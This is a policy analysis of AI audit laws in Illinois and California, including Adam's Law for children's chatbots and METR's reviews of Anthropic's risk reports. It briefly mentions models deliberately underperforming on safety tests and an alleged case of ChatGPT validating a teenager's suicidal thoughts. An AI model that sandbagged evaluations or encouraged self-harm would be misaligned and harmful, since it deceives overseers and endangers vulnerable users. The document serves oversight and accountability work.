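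Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, under the same rules as in SB 53. The act gives officials no clear right to the full text, even on request. But it exempts any unredacted report they hold from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

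A developer that fails to get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The same maximums apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so an unfavorable report could lead to a penalty for the conduct it describes. The act does not penalize auditors for carelessness.

It also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the 30 days begin only when the report arrives, so a developer that signed a contract in December 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029.

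### Beside a voluntary audit in California

The table compares the Illinois audit with a voluntary one under AB 1405's rules, which apply from 2029.

| | Illinois audit | Voluntary audit of SB 53 compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether it happens | The law | The developer |
| Scope | All of section 10 | Whatever the developer and auditor agree |
| Auditor's expertise | Must include experience with frontier safety experts | The assigned staff must have suitable knowledge and skills |
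| Access to records | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Whatever the developer allows |
| Overall conclusion on compliance | Required | Optional |
| Gaps in evidence or access | No specific rule | Must appear in the report |
| Who sees the report | The public and two state offices, with redactions | The developer |

The right to unredacted records probably helps an auditor more than anything in AB 1405, but California's rule on gaps is still useful. If an Illinois developer wrongly withheld a log, the auditor would have to describe its methods and the kind of information it had reviewed, but the state's act does not specifically require the auditor to say what was missing.

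Publication may matter most to California. Developers will almost certainly use one framework for both states, since both require it to cover the same ten subjects. In the example above, the published report would describe a commitment the developer broke in a framework that SB 53 also requires it to follow. The California Attorney General could read the report on the company's website and start an investigation. California would then benefit from a compulsory audit, even though its Legislature dropped that requirement.

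### One engagement for both states

A single team could do most of the testing for both laws. It would compare the same framework with the same release logs, test results and approvals, then write either two reports or one covering both states' requirements. SB 813's clause on accepting similar audits would add little, because no California statute requires a frontier audit that an Illinois report could replace. The Illinois act also has a substitution clause, but it covers only federal rules with audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to the act's own. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that would license IVOs, might one day qualify because it would also require large frontier developers to hire them for audits, according to DLA Piper (2026).

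An auditor who took on both jobs would have to follow the stricter rule on each point. A small shareholding in the developer would probably disqualify the firm in Illinois, whereas the test under AB 1405 is whether the holding would reasonably be expected to impair the firm's independence. The Illinois text has no equivalent of California's 12-month rule for people who used to work at the developer.

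The most awkward conflict is over record-keeping. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or from copying or removing documents. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years. A developer that imposed every restriction Illinois permits could prevent its auditor from complying with California law. The developer and auditor could agree on a secure archive that the auditor controls, but they would need to do so before the work began.

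Even an auditor hired only for an Illinois audit may have to register in California from 2029, because SB 53 also requires most of the controls that will satisfy Illinois law. The auditor could argue that it was assessing compliance with another state's law, but that argument seems weaker if the work is done at a San Francisco office. Ideally, GovOps would clarify before 2029 whether such auditors must register.

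Illinois is likely to give frontier auditors, including those in California, their first legally required work. Adam's Law creates separate demand for audits of children's chatbots, but those need different expertise. The Illinois requirement takes effect on GovOps's deadline for finishing its IVO criteria, a year before the ban on unregistered auditors. Firms that want Illinois work will have to show competence in frontier safety. Designation by California as an IVO would be good evidence of that competence, if GovOps designates any firms in time.

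The market will be small, however. Wiener told the September 2025 hearing that only "a limited number of labs" train such large models, and each needs one audit a year. Two or three firms might do all the audits. They would gain experience quickly, but a firm with so few possible clients would risk losing a large share of its revenue by offending one.

### The argument for compulsion

When audits are voluntary, the companies with the weakest controls have the most reason to refuse them, so readers of audit reports learn little about the developers that most need oversight. A company that agrees to an audit can still limit what the auditor sees, as OpenAI did when it let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack.

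The working group's account of the energy industry is the best evidence for compulsory audits. Energy companies had run simulations that predicted serious and possibly irreversible harm, but kept the results in internal documents. The group argued that independent assessment could have given policymakers reliable evidence in time to limit the damage. This example supports compulsory disclosure of research at least as much as audits, since an auditor who only checked procedures might never have seen the simulations. Illinois's law comes closer to addressing this problem than a voluntary audit does, because its auditors can see the full risk assessments behind the published summaries.

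Competition is another reason to make audits compulsory. In its letter supporting SB 53, quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Anthropic was arguing for compulsory disclosure, but the same reasoning applies to audits. A developer that pays for a demanding audit loses time and risks embarrassment, which a rival can avoid by declining one. Compulsory audits also have a precedent outside AI. The law firm Cooley points out in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires third-party audits of online services.

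### The argument against it

The objection about standards is the most serious, and the working group recorded it even though it favored outside assessment. People who commented on its draft in March 2025 described an immature field with no agreed evaluation standards, whose evaluators struggled to get access to models. An audit requirement gives evaluators access by law, but it cannot produce standards. The Assembly committee replied that governments can help a useful market grow, and that waiting for a catastrophe would benefit only bad actors. This reply is fair for audits that check dated records, but less convincing for audits that judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good.

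Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. If an audit cost $2 million, that would be 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and much less for the leading ones. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that TechNet opposed the Illinois audit clause during the debate. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, had argued that SB 53's written protocols would divert time and money from actual harms to hypothetical ones. Staff time is a more plausible worry, because the few people who can answer an auditor's technical questions are often the ones who run the safety tests.

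Auditors' access to secrets is a risk. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned in 2025 that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the risk summaries that SB 53 sends to the state. An auditor with the complete assessments would be a more attractive target. The Illinois act's on-site restrictions reduce that risk, but they also let the company under audit set many of the auditor's working conditions.

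A compulsory audit with a published report could also strengthen developers' existing incentive to keep their frameworks vague. The clause that California dropped included a clarity test that would have partly countered this incentive, but Illinois has no such test. If California lawmakers take up the November 2026 proposal for compulsory independent verification, they would be wise to restore the clarity test.

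## What an audit of a frontier developer could test

Before an auditor can check whether a developer keeps its promises, someone has to decide which promises SB 53 enforces. Anthropic has at least two relevant documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers topics such as risk reports, redactions and outside reviewers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company also announced a framework written for that law. Anthropic's July 2026 page on its voluntary commitments lists the two under separate names and calls the second the Frontier Compliance Framework.

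If a promise appears only in the scaling policy, breaking it may not violate SB 53. The Attorney General could argue that the policy is also a framework under the act, because the Legislature defined that term broadly. An auditor could avoid the dispute by checking both documents and noting which one each finding concerns. The auditor would also need the version in force on the day of each event. Version 3.4 of the scaling policy took effect on July 8, 2026, so an earlier version applies to a test from June.

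### Three commitments

The example below concerns a fictional developer that released five models in 2029 and has one framework under SB 53. Two of its commitments resemble ones in Anthropic's policy, and the third, on testing, is invented. All the findings are fictional.

The developer promises to test every model before release to see whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. An auditor would ask for the release log, the test procedure, the raw results and a record of which version of each model the developer tested. For four of the five models, the developer tested the version that customers received. It trained the fifth for another two weeks after the test and did not retest it. That is a deficiency because the extra training could have changed what the model can do.

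The auditor should also recalculate the developer's summaries from the raw results. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Hardly anyone could have caught the mistake without seeing the individual answers.

Even with perfect records, the auditor could not verify that a low score means a model is harmless, because the testers may have used poor prompts or the model may have deliberately underperformed. High scores can also be hard to interpret. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have "saturated", meaning models score so high that the tests no longer measure further improvement.

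The second commitment concerns approval. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on a "marginal risk assessment". This is an estimate of how much risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The fictional developer has the same rule and a similar trust. An auditor would compare the minutes of both bodies with the release log and check that they approved the final report instead of an early draft. For the one release where the developer relied on marginal risk, its board approved the report in time, but the trustees approved it three days after the model came out.

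The auditor would find it harder to tell whether the other four releases also needed approval, because the developer decides whether marginal risk played a part in its reasoning. The auditor would want to read earlier drafts of those four reports, in case one had included a marginal risk argument that someone cut to avoid a board vote. If the developer refuses to provide the drafts, the auditor can't rule out such a cut. The auditor also couldn't prove from any document how carefully the trustees read the report they approved.

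Some security controls run automatically, and an auditor should test them by using them. As ai.rud.is points out, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous use. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and an auditor who only read the written procedure would probably have missed it too. Sending messages that ought to trigger the classifiers, through every route customers use, would have been more likely to expose it.

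The third commitment is a judgment about future risk. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes this threshold as two conditions. First, the company observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI's automation of research plausibly explains the increase, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

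Suppose the fictional developer has promised to decide every quarter whether it has crossed such a threshold. An auditor would ask for the benchmark scores, the forecasts, the historical rate used for comparison and the signed decision. The developer has no decision for the third quarter. Its fourth-quarter decision is based only on observed progress, although the rule also covers expected progress. The auditor can report both deficiencies without knowing how fast the research is going.

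The auditor could check whether staff used the data they had when making forecasts and whether anyone recorded a disagreement. It could not verify the forecasts themselves, and the care taken in making a forecast does not determine whether it turns out right.

### The audit report

Under the six elements that AB 1405 requires, the report on the fictional developer might look like this in outline:

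| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope and objectives | Compliance during 2029 with the framework's commitments on biological testing, approval of risk reports and accelerated research |
| Results and supporting documents | One of five released models differed from the tested version. Trustees approved one report three days late. One quarterly decision is missing and another ignores expected progress. Logs, minutes and decisions attached. |
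| Measures to address deficiencies | Have the release software block any version without a matching test and all required approvals. Use a form for quarterly decisions that asks about both observed and expected progress. |
| Internal standards and protocols | The developer put all three protocols in place but did not fully follow any of them. |
| Limitations | The auditor did not assess whether the biological test measures real help to a novice, or whether the forecasts are accurate. The developer withheld earlier drafts of four risk reports, so the auditor could not determine whether those releases also needed approval. |
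| Signed statement | The auditor conducted the audit in accordance with AB 1405. Signed and dated February 2030. |

The limitations may be the most worrying part of this report. The trustees' approval was embarrassingly late, but they did approve the release. The withheld drafts might show that the board and trustees never considered four releases they should have. A reader who skipped to the list of deficiencies would miss that possibility.

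### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and a review of the section on automated research in the company's August risk report.

METR had much better access than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project occupied roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees between August 12 and October 29, and METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times. METR says it saw internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, in a description quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

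The access still had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the same index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

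Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. That table is similar to the statement of limitations under AB 1405, except that the table is public.

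METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the public risk report, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

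An ordinary auditor could have found that difference by comparing the two versions. It probably isn't a materially misleading statement under SB 53, since the public sentence matched the company's central estimate. A sentence about the speed of research also probably doesn't concern "catastrophic risk" as the act defines it. Still, readers of the public version would have wanted to know how close to two the estimate was.

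Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold remained in dispute for only a few more days. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public report that it already had. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

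METR assessed whether Anthropic's threshold decision was correct. Its staff had to judge which benchmarks to trust and what past rate to compare them with, and they did not all agree. A controls auditor with the same access would have checked whether Anthropic made the decision when the policy required it and used the right data. That check would have avoided most of those judgments, but it would have missed METR's most important finding.

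The two kinds of work also have different rules on conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. AB 1405 would prohibit a person from negotiating such a job while taking part in a covered AI audit, even if a colleague reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Registered auditors hoping for repeat business will face similar pressure.

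### Would evaluators have to register?

From 2029, anyone who conducts a covered AI audit must be on California's registry. No court or agency has decided whether an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems" includes work like METR's or the capability evaluations that a developer promises in its framework, so what follows is interpretation.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises that an outside laboratory will test each model for biological risks, the developer needs that test to comply with state law. The test is then arguably a "process" necessary for compliance, and the laboratory would have to register. The argument for registration is stronger for METR's review of the August risk report. A risk report is the product of an internal process, and METR assessed whether that process had reached a sound conclusion. If the developer's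 SB 53 framework requires such reports, the review looks much like an audit of a control.

On the opposite reading, a laboratory that tests a model is carrying out the process, not auditing it. An auditor would later check that the laboratory did the test. The laboratory examines the model or its risks, while the definition mentions only controls, processes and systems "implemented for" a model. METR's acceleration assessment is even further from the definition, because it measured how fast a company's research was progressing.

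Section 11549.86(a) of AB 1405 also weakens the case for registration. It provides that the chapter does not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by another statute that took effect earlier. If SB 53, which is already in force, turns a promised evaluation into a legally required audit, this clause may exempt the evaluation from the registry. A supporter of registration could answer that SB 53 requires compliance with a framework, not an audit, but that answer makes it harder to argue that the evaluation is an audit at all.

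Unpaid reviewers may also be unable to register, because only those who work "on behalf of a third party" can do so. METR took no payment and published its findings for everyone, so it is debatable on whose behalf it worked. If METR, like a developer's internal audit department, could not register, the ban would prevent its review if that review were a covered AI audit. Lawmakers probably did not intend that.

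A pure capability evaluation probably does not require registration. It is less clear whether tests of safeguards do. A classifier that screens conversations is plainly a "system" implemented for a model. If a developer commits in its framework to using one, an outside firm hired to check whether it works is assessing a system that the developer needs for compliance. OpenAI's outside assessors could face this question, since *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes them as evaluating safeguards and monitoring systems as well as model alignment.

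GovOps can settle most of this by regulation, and doing so well before 2029 would help evaluators. Until then, a cautious firm might use separate contracts for testing the model and testing the controls. The drawback of registering just in case is that AB 1405's rules on hiring, conflicts and record-keeping would then govern any part of the work that counted as a covered AI audit.

### What access and standards auditors have

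Evaluators currently get access through agreements with developers, and the terms vary widely. For a pilot review of sabotage risk, METR (2025) received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it could compare them. A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to rely solely on the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, though it made no redactions. That review and METR's eleven-week investigation concerned the same August report, so readers who saw "reviewed by METR" could easily have assumed that both involved the same depth of scrutiny.

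Developers are starting to offer outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The company wrote that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its own program, which has protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. AB 1405 covers some of the same subjects, but it doesn't entitle an auditor to any of this access, and the developers can change their terms.

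Standards are less developed. Accountants' attestation standards cover how to gather evidence and report on it, which is most of what an auditor needs to check a release log. They don't set the difficulty of a biological test or the baseline period for measuring the speed of research. METR has published an approach to risk assessment, but it is one organization's method. Until evaluators agree on more of these questions, a registered auditor will find it much easier to defend a finding about a missing signature than one about a weak test.

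### Auditing against a weak framework

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much a compliance audit can miss. The company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, based partly on other evidence, but found that the report did not adequately support it. The company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and answer options that were too coarse. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

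Suppose a framework required only that the developer publish a risk report by a certain date, and the developer did so. An auditor would find that the developer had followed the framework. The small survey would not be a deficiency, because the developer never promised a larger one. The miscounted answer might be a deficiency if the framework also required accurate reporting. The auditor could give the developer a nearly perfect result for a report that METR considered inadequate.

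Aspirations are even harder to audit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". No auditor could find a developer in breach of a commitment worded that way. But the paper also proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. If a framework adopted that rule, an auditor could match each such run with a dated document, although judging the quality of the argument would still take an expert.

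An audit against a weak framework can still expose controls that exist only on paper and public claims that contradict internal records. It can also draw attention to the framework's weakness. If the audit covers the whole framework and the auditor can't find a way to test a promise of "appropriate safeguards", the report should list that promise as a limitation. A long list of such limitations would give a developer some reason to write clearer promises, but only if a customer, an insurer or the state can read the report.

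## Adam's Law: the compulsory audit of children's chatbots

Adam's Law (SB 1119) requires large companies that offer companion chatbots to children to hire an auditor, whereas SB 53 leaves that choice to developers. The state receives a summary of the audit results. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

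### Which companies the law covers

Adam's Law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, a 2025 law on the same products. The definition covers AI systems that converse in a human-like way and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or business purposes, certain video game characters and certain voice-activated speakers.

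Replika and Character.AI, which companies market as friends or partners, plainly qualify as companion chatbots. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini very probably do too, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how its maker advertises it. The Assembly privacy committee wrote that both can qualify, and the law firm ZwillGen writes that the definition is presumably aimed at most general-purpose language models. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with bots designed to form personal bonds, but it does so to describe the market, not to interpret the definition.

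An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. A startup that builds a companion app on a frontier developer's model would therefore be the operator of that app, while the developer is the operator of its own assistant. Colleges and employers are exempt if they offer a chatbot only for education or work.

Most of the duties apply only to operators that allow users under 18. A company that bars children must still determine its users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it doesn't need an audit. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, announced a ban on minors after several lawsuits, so it may not need an audit.

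Until January 1, 2032, the audit section exempts operators with revenue below $500 million in the previous calendar year. A fiscal analysis by the California Legislature cited an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide, and most of their makers are surely below that revenue threshold. The first audits will therefore mainly cover large companies whose assistants teenagers use. The Assembly privacy committee's list of companies that had added controls for young users includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Snap.

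SB 53 also covers some of these companies. California will make OpenAI hire an auditor to check whether ChatGPT stops a 15-year-old after an hour, but not to check its safeguards against biological weapons. SB 53's revenue test counts affiliates, while Adam's Law does not mention them, so a parent company might try to avoid the audit until 2032 by running its chatbot through a subsidiary with little revenue of its own.

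### What the auditor has to check

The chaptered text on GovBuddy contains seven main groups of duties.

| Duty | Main requirements | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Age determination | Use the age signal from the user's device or app store, or a fallback the law names; otherwise protect every user as a child | Whether each signal leads to the right account settings |
| Risk assessment | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures against them | Release log, dated assessments, test results |
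| Crisis protocol | Refer children to crisis services; if there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, notify a linked parent or offer direct access to a crisis line | Test conversations, records of past alerts |
| Default settings | No memory between conversations, with an exception for users aged 16 and 17; no push notifications; one hour per session and two hours per day | Test accounts, usage logs |
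| Harmful outputs | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output, including sexual material, romantic interest, claims to be human and encouragement to hide use from parents | Filter settings, evaluation results, new test conversations |
| Advertising and data | No sale of children's data; no ads based on their behavior on other sites; clear labels on permitted ads | Advertising settings, contracts with data buyers |
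| Incident reporting | A public channel through which outsiders can report risks to the operator | Test reports, case log |

The risk assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. A chatbot already on the market needs no assessment until its operator substantially modifies it. An earlier version of the bill set a deadline of July 1, 2027 for existing chatbots as well, but lawmakers deleted it, according to the marked-up versions in CalMatters (2026). Operators update their chatbots so often that this exemption will probably matter only briefly.

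If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Operators don't have to report deaths or injuries to the state, though the earlier text would have required a report to local authorities and the Attorney General within 12 hours. The Attorney General's office will now have to rely largely on its own public complaint channel, which it must open by January 1, 2028.

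Operators must determine users' ages from January 1, 2027, but the safeguards and advertising rules don't start until July 1. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, and nothing in the text delays that deletion. Those rules require operators to tell minors they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. They will apparently end six months before the new safeguards start, although SB 243's suicide-prevention protocol for all users will remain.

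### Testing the one-hour limit

By default, an operator must limit a child's "single continuous usage session" to one hour, and only a parent can change that setting. The law does not define a continuous session, so the operator has to choose how long a break must be before a new session begins. A child who chats for 50 minutes, eats dinner and comes back has probably started a new session, but a two-minute break to fetch a drink shouldn't count as starting one.

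Suppose an operator treats a session as continuous until the child has been inactive for 15 minutes. It limits sessions with a timer that starts with the child's first message and closes the chat after 60 minutes. An auditor would first look for ways around the timer. It might ignore voice conversations, or restart when the child opens a new chat. A child might also be able to lift the limit by unlinking the parent's account, although the law forbids any change to the defaults when no parent account is linked.

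The auditor would then check a month of usage, using the times of individual messages because the timer's own log would repeat any mistake the timer made. The records show two million sessions on children's accounts, of which 3,100 lasted more than an hour. In 2,900 of those, a parent had raised the limit. In the other 200, the user switched from a phone to a laptop partway through, and the timer restarted on the second device. The auditor would confirm the fault by switching devices on a test account.

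The audit report must describe and explain "material deviations" from the law. The operator might call this one immaterial because it affected one session in 10,000. The auditor could reply that any child with two devices can get around the limit, and that few have noticed so far. A prosecutor could seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation. If the 200 sessions involved 150 children, the maximum would be $750,000 with one violation per child, or $1 million if each session counted separately.

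The test would miss children whom the operator treats as adults. If a parent set up a tablet for an adult and then gave it to a ten-year-old, the operator would receive an adult signal and the timer would never start. The auditor could confirm that the operator had handled the signal correctly, but would probably not discover that the user was a child.

Harmful outputs are much harder to test than time limits. The list includes praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a compliment on a school essay qualifies. The operator must take "reasonable measures" against such outputs, so a single excessive compliment does not by itself break the law. An auditor would have to examine how the operator measured flattery, how often it still occurred, and what the operator did about it.

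The report must include documentation of how the operator tested whether its measures work. Child safety audits will therefore involve more evaluation evidence than the definition suggests, and an auditor who has only checked approvals and logs would struggle to assess it.

### Two versions of the audit section

The chaptered law contains two versions of section 21814, which governs the audit. One applies only if AB 1405 does not become law, and the other only if AB 1405 is chaptered and takes effect by January 1, 2027. AB 1405 is now law and takes effect on that date, so the latter version applies.

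The official digest at the head of the bill describes the version that will not apply. It says the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, but the operative version has no such requirement. The operative version also lacks the other version's rules that the auditor must be competent, follow professional standards, disclose conflicts of interest and have no financial interest in the operator. Lawmakers presumably thought those rules unnecessary because AB 1405 has its own. AB 1405 requires a signed statement from the auditor, but not under penalty of perjury.

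The operator of a chatbot already on the market must have its first audit done by January 1, 2029. A chatbot launched after that date needs an audit before its release. The operator must repeat the audit every two years, and also before releasing a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Since the operator writes the risk assessment, it has an incentive to conclude that the risk has not increased. An auditor could check old assessments for that bias at the next regular audit.

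One audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots. An audit under another law also counts if its scope is substantially similar, but an Illinois audit of catastrophic risks would be far too different to qualify.

Adam's Law gives the auditor a right to all documentation reasonably necessary for the work, a right that AB 1405 alone does not provide. As in Illinois, the operator may restrict note-taking and copying, which could again conflict with AB 1405's record-keeping rule.

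The report has to describe whether the operator "established and adhered to" policies and practices for complying with the law. It must contain:

- the policies for each requirement;
- the measures against harm to children, with the evidence from testing them;
- the controls for the child safeguards and for the advertising and data rules;
- any material deviations, with an explanation;
- a detailed assessment of the controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them.

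An earlier version required the auditor to say whether the operator had "substantially complied", the phrase Illinois uses. The enacted wording requires less of an overall judgment, although an auditor who lists several material deviations leaves little doubt that the operator fell short of that standard.

### Who sees the results

Operators submit audit findings to the Attorney General, who can also request an audit report for cause. Descriptions of the law conflict on whether the Attorney General receives the reports because each covers only one of these provisions. Padilla's office wrote that operators would submit the findings, while the official digest mentions only the power to request a report.

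Within 30 business days of receiving the report, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary of the auditor's findings on all five subjects. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause". The operator then has 30 business days to hand it over and may redact trade secrets and private information if it explains what it withheld. The operator must also publish a high-level summary on its website within 90 days of the audit report. GovBuddy's overview of the bill mentions an annual public report by the Attorney General, but lawmakers had deleted that requirement.

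The operator writes both summaries. One of its officers must attest that the version for the Attorney General is accurate, though expressly not under penalty of perjury. The law does not define "cause". A summary that disclosed a material deviation would presumably be enough, and a series of complaints from parents might be too. But if the operator left the deviation out, the Attorney General might never have a reason to ask for the report.

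A full report held by the Attorney General is confidential, although the office can use it to enforce the law. The confidentiality clause does not mention the summaries, so a journalist could try to obtain them through a public records request. Operators would probably object that the Legislature meant to protect their proprietary information.

The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue over a missed audit, but the penalty is hard to calculate. It depends on the number of "affected" children, and the law does not specify how many children a missing audit affects. If every child who uses the chatbot counted, an operator with one million child users could in theory face a penalty of up to $5 billion for a single negligent violation, though a court would be unlikely to impose anything close to that.

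Families cannot sue over a missed audit, but they can sue if a child suffers actual harm because the operator broke the rules on crisis response, protective design, default settings, AI notices or harmful outputs. They could then ask the court to order the operator to produce its audit reports.

### Must these auditors register?

The registration rule applies to child safety audits only if they are also covered AI audits, and all of them are. The two definitions are nearly identical, except that AB 1405 refers to "an AI system or model" and "state law", while Adam's Law refers to "a companion chatbot" and "this chapter". A companion chatbot is an AI system, and the chapter is part of state law, so AB 1405's definition includes every audit that meets the one in Adam's Law.

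The definition in Adam's Law is narrower in two other ways. It requires "an independent third-party auditor", which rules out the operator's own audit department. It also covers controls, processes *and* systems, where AB 1405 has "or". Reading the operator's written procedures without testing its software would therefore count as a covered AI audit, but arguably not as a child safety audit.

Operators of existing chatbots must complete an audit by January 1, 2029, the day the ban on unregistered auditors begins. Lawmakers moved this deadline back from July 2027, presumably to match the registry, but almost all of the first audits will still take place in 2028 or earlier, before auditors have to register.

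This could leave the first audits with almost no rules on independence. AB 1405's rules bind only registered auditors, and the operative version of section 21814 has none of its own. An operator might hire a firm in which it owns shares, or the firm that built its session timer. The main obstacle would be a court's strict interpretation of the word "independent" in the definition. GovOps could reduce the problem by opening the registry early, since auditors who registered in 2028 would have to follow AB 1405's rules at once.

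Section 11549.86(a) determines whether auditors must register for later audits. It keeps AB 1405 from affecting certain audits under other statutes, but the California Legislature's text requires those statutes to become operative "prior to the effective dates of this chapter".

An auditor who did not want to register would emphasize the plural "dates". AB 1405 as a whole has a single effective date, January 1, 2027, so the plural might refer to the dates when its various duties begin, chiefly January 1, 2029. The audit section of Adam's Law becomes operative two years before that, and requiring registration would "affect" the audit by limiting who can do it. On this reading, child safety auditors would never have to register.

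GovOps could reply that "effective" and "operative" mean different things in California law and that the clause uses both words. AB 1405's effective date is January 1, 2027. The audit section of Adam's Law depends on AB 1405 taking effect, so the earliest it can become operative is that same day, which is not "prior".

The second reading is probably right, mainly because of the two versions of section 21814. Lawmakers removed the independence rules from Adam's Law on the condition that AB 1405 became law. If AB 1405 exempted these audits, its passage would have left child safety audits with weaker rules than if it had failed. Firms will probably register either way, since paying an annual fee is safer than risking the sale of unlawful audits.

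### How the audit clause changed

Lawmakers first considered compulsory chatbot audits in 2025. A draft of SB 243 required regular audits by an independent third party and a public summary of the results, according to a California State Assembly analysis. TechNet later wrote that lawmakers had removed the requirement after companies explained its cost and the risk to their proprietary information.

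Newsom signed SB 243 without the audits and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that he thought might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. In the veto message, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), he promised to work with lawmakers on another bill. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a ballot measure that included audits. They put it on hold after other child safety groups criticized it, and lawmakers based SB 1119 on its framework.

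| | Text of April 28, 2026 | Text before the last amendments | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over auditors | The Attorney General certifies them and writes regulations | Rules on competence and independence in the bill | AB 1405, from 2029 |
| First audit of existing chatbots | Within 180 days of the regulations | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2029 |
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years | Every two years |
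| Full report | Goes to the Attorney General | Goes to the Attorney General, with a redacted copy online | Attorney General can request it for cause |
| Researchers' access | Yes, under conditions | Yes, under conditions | None |

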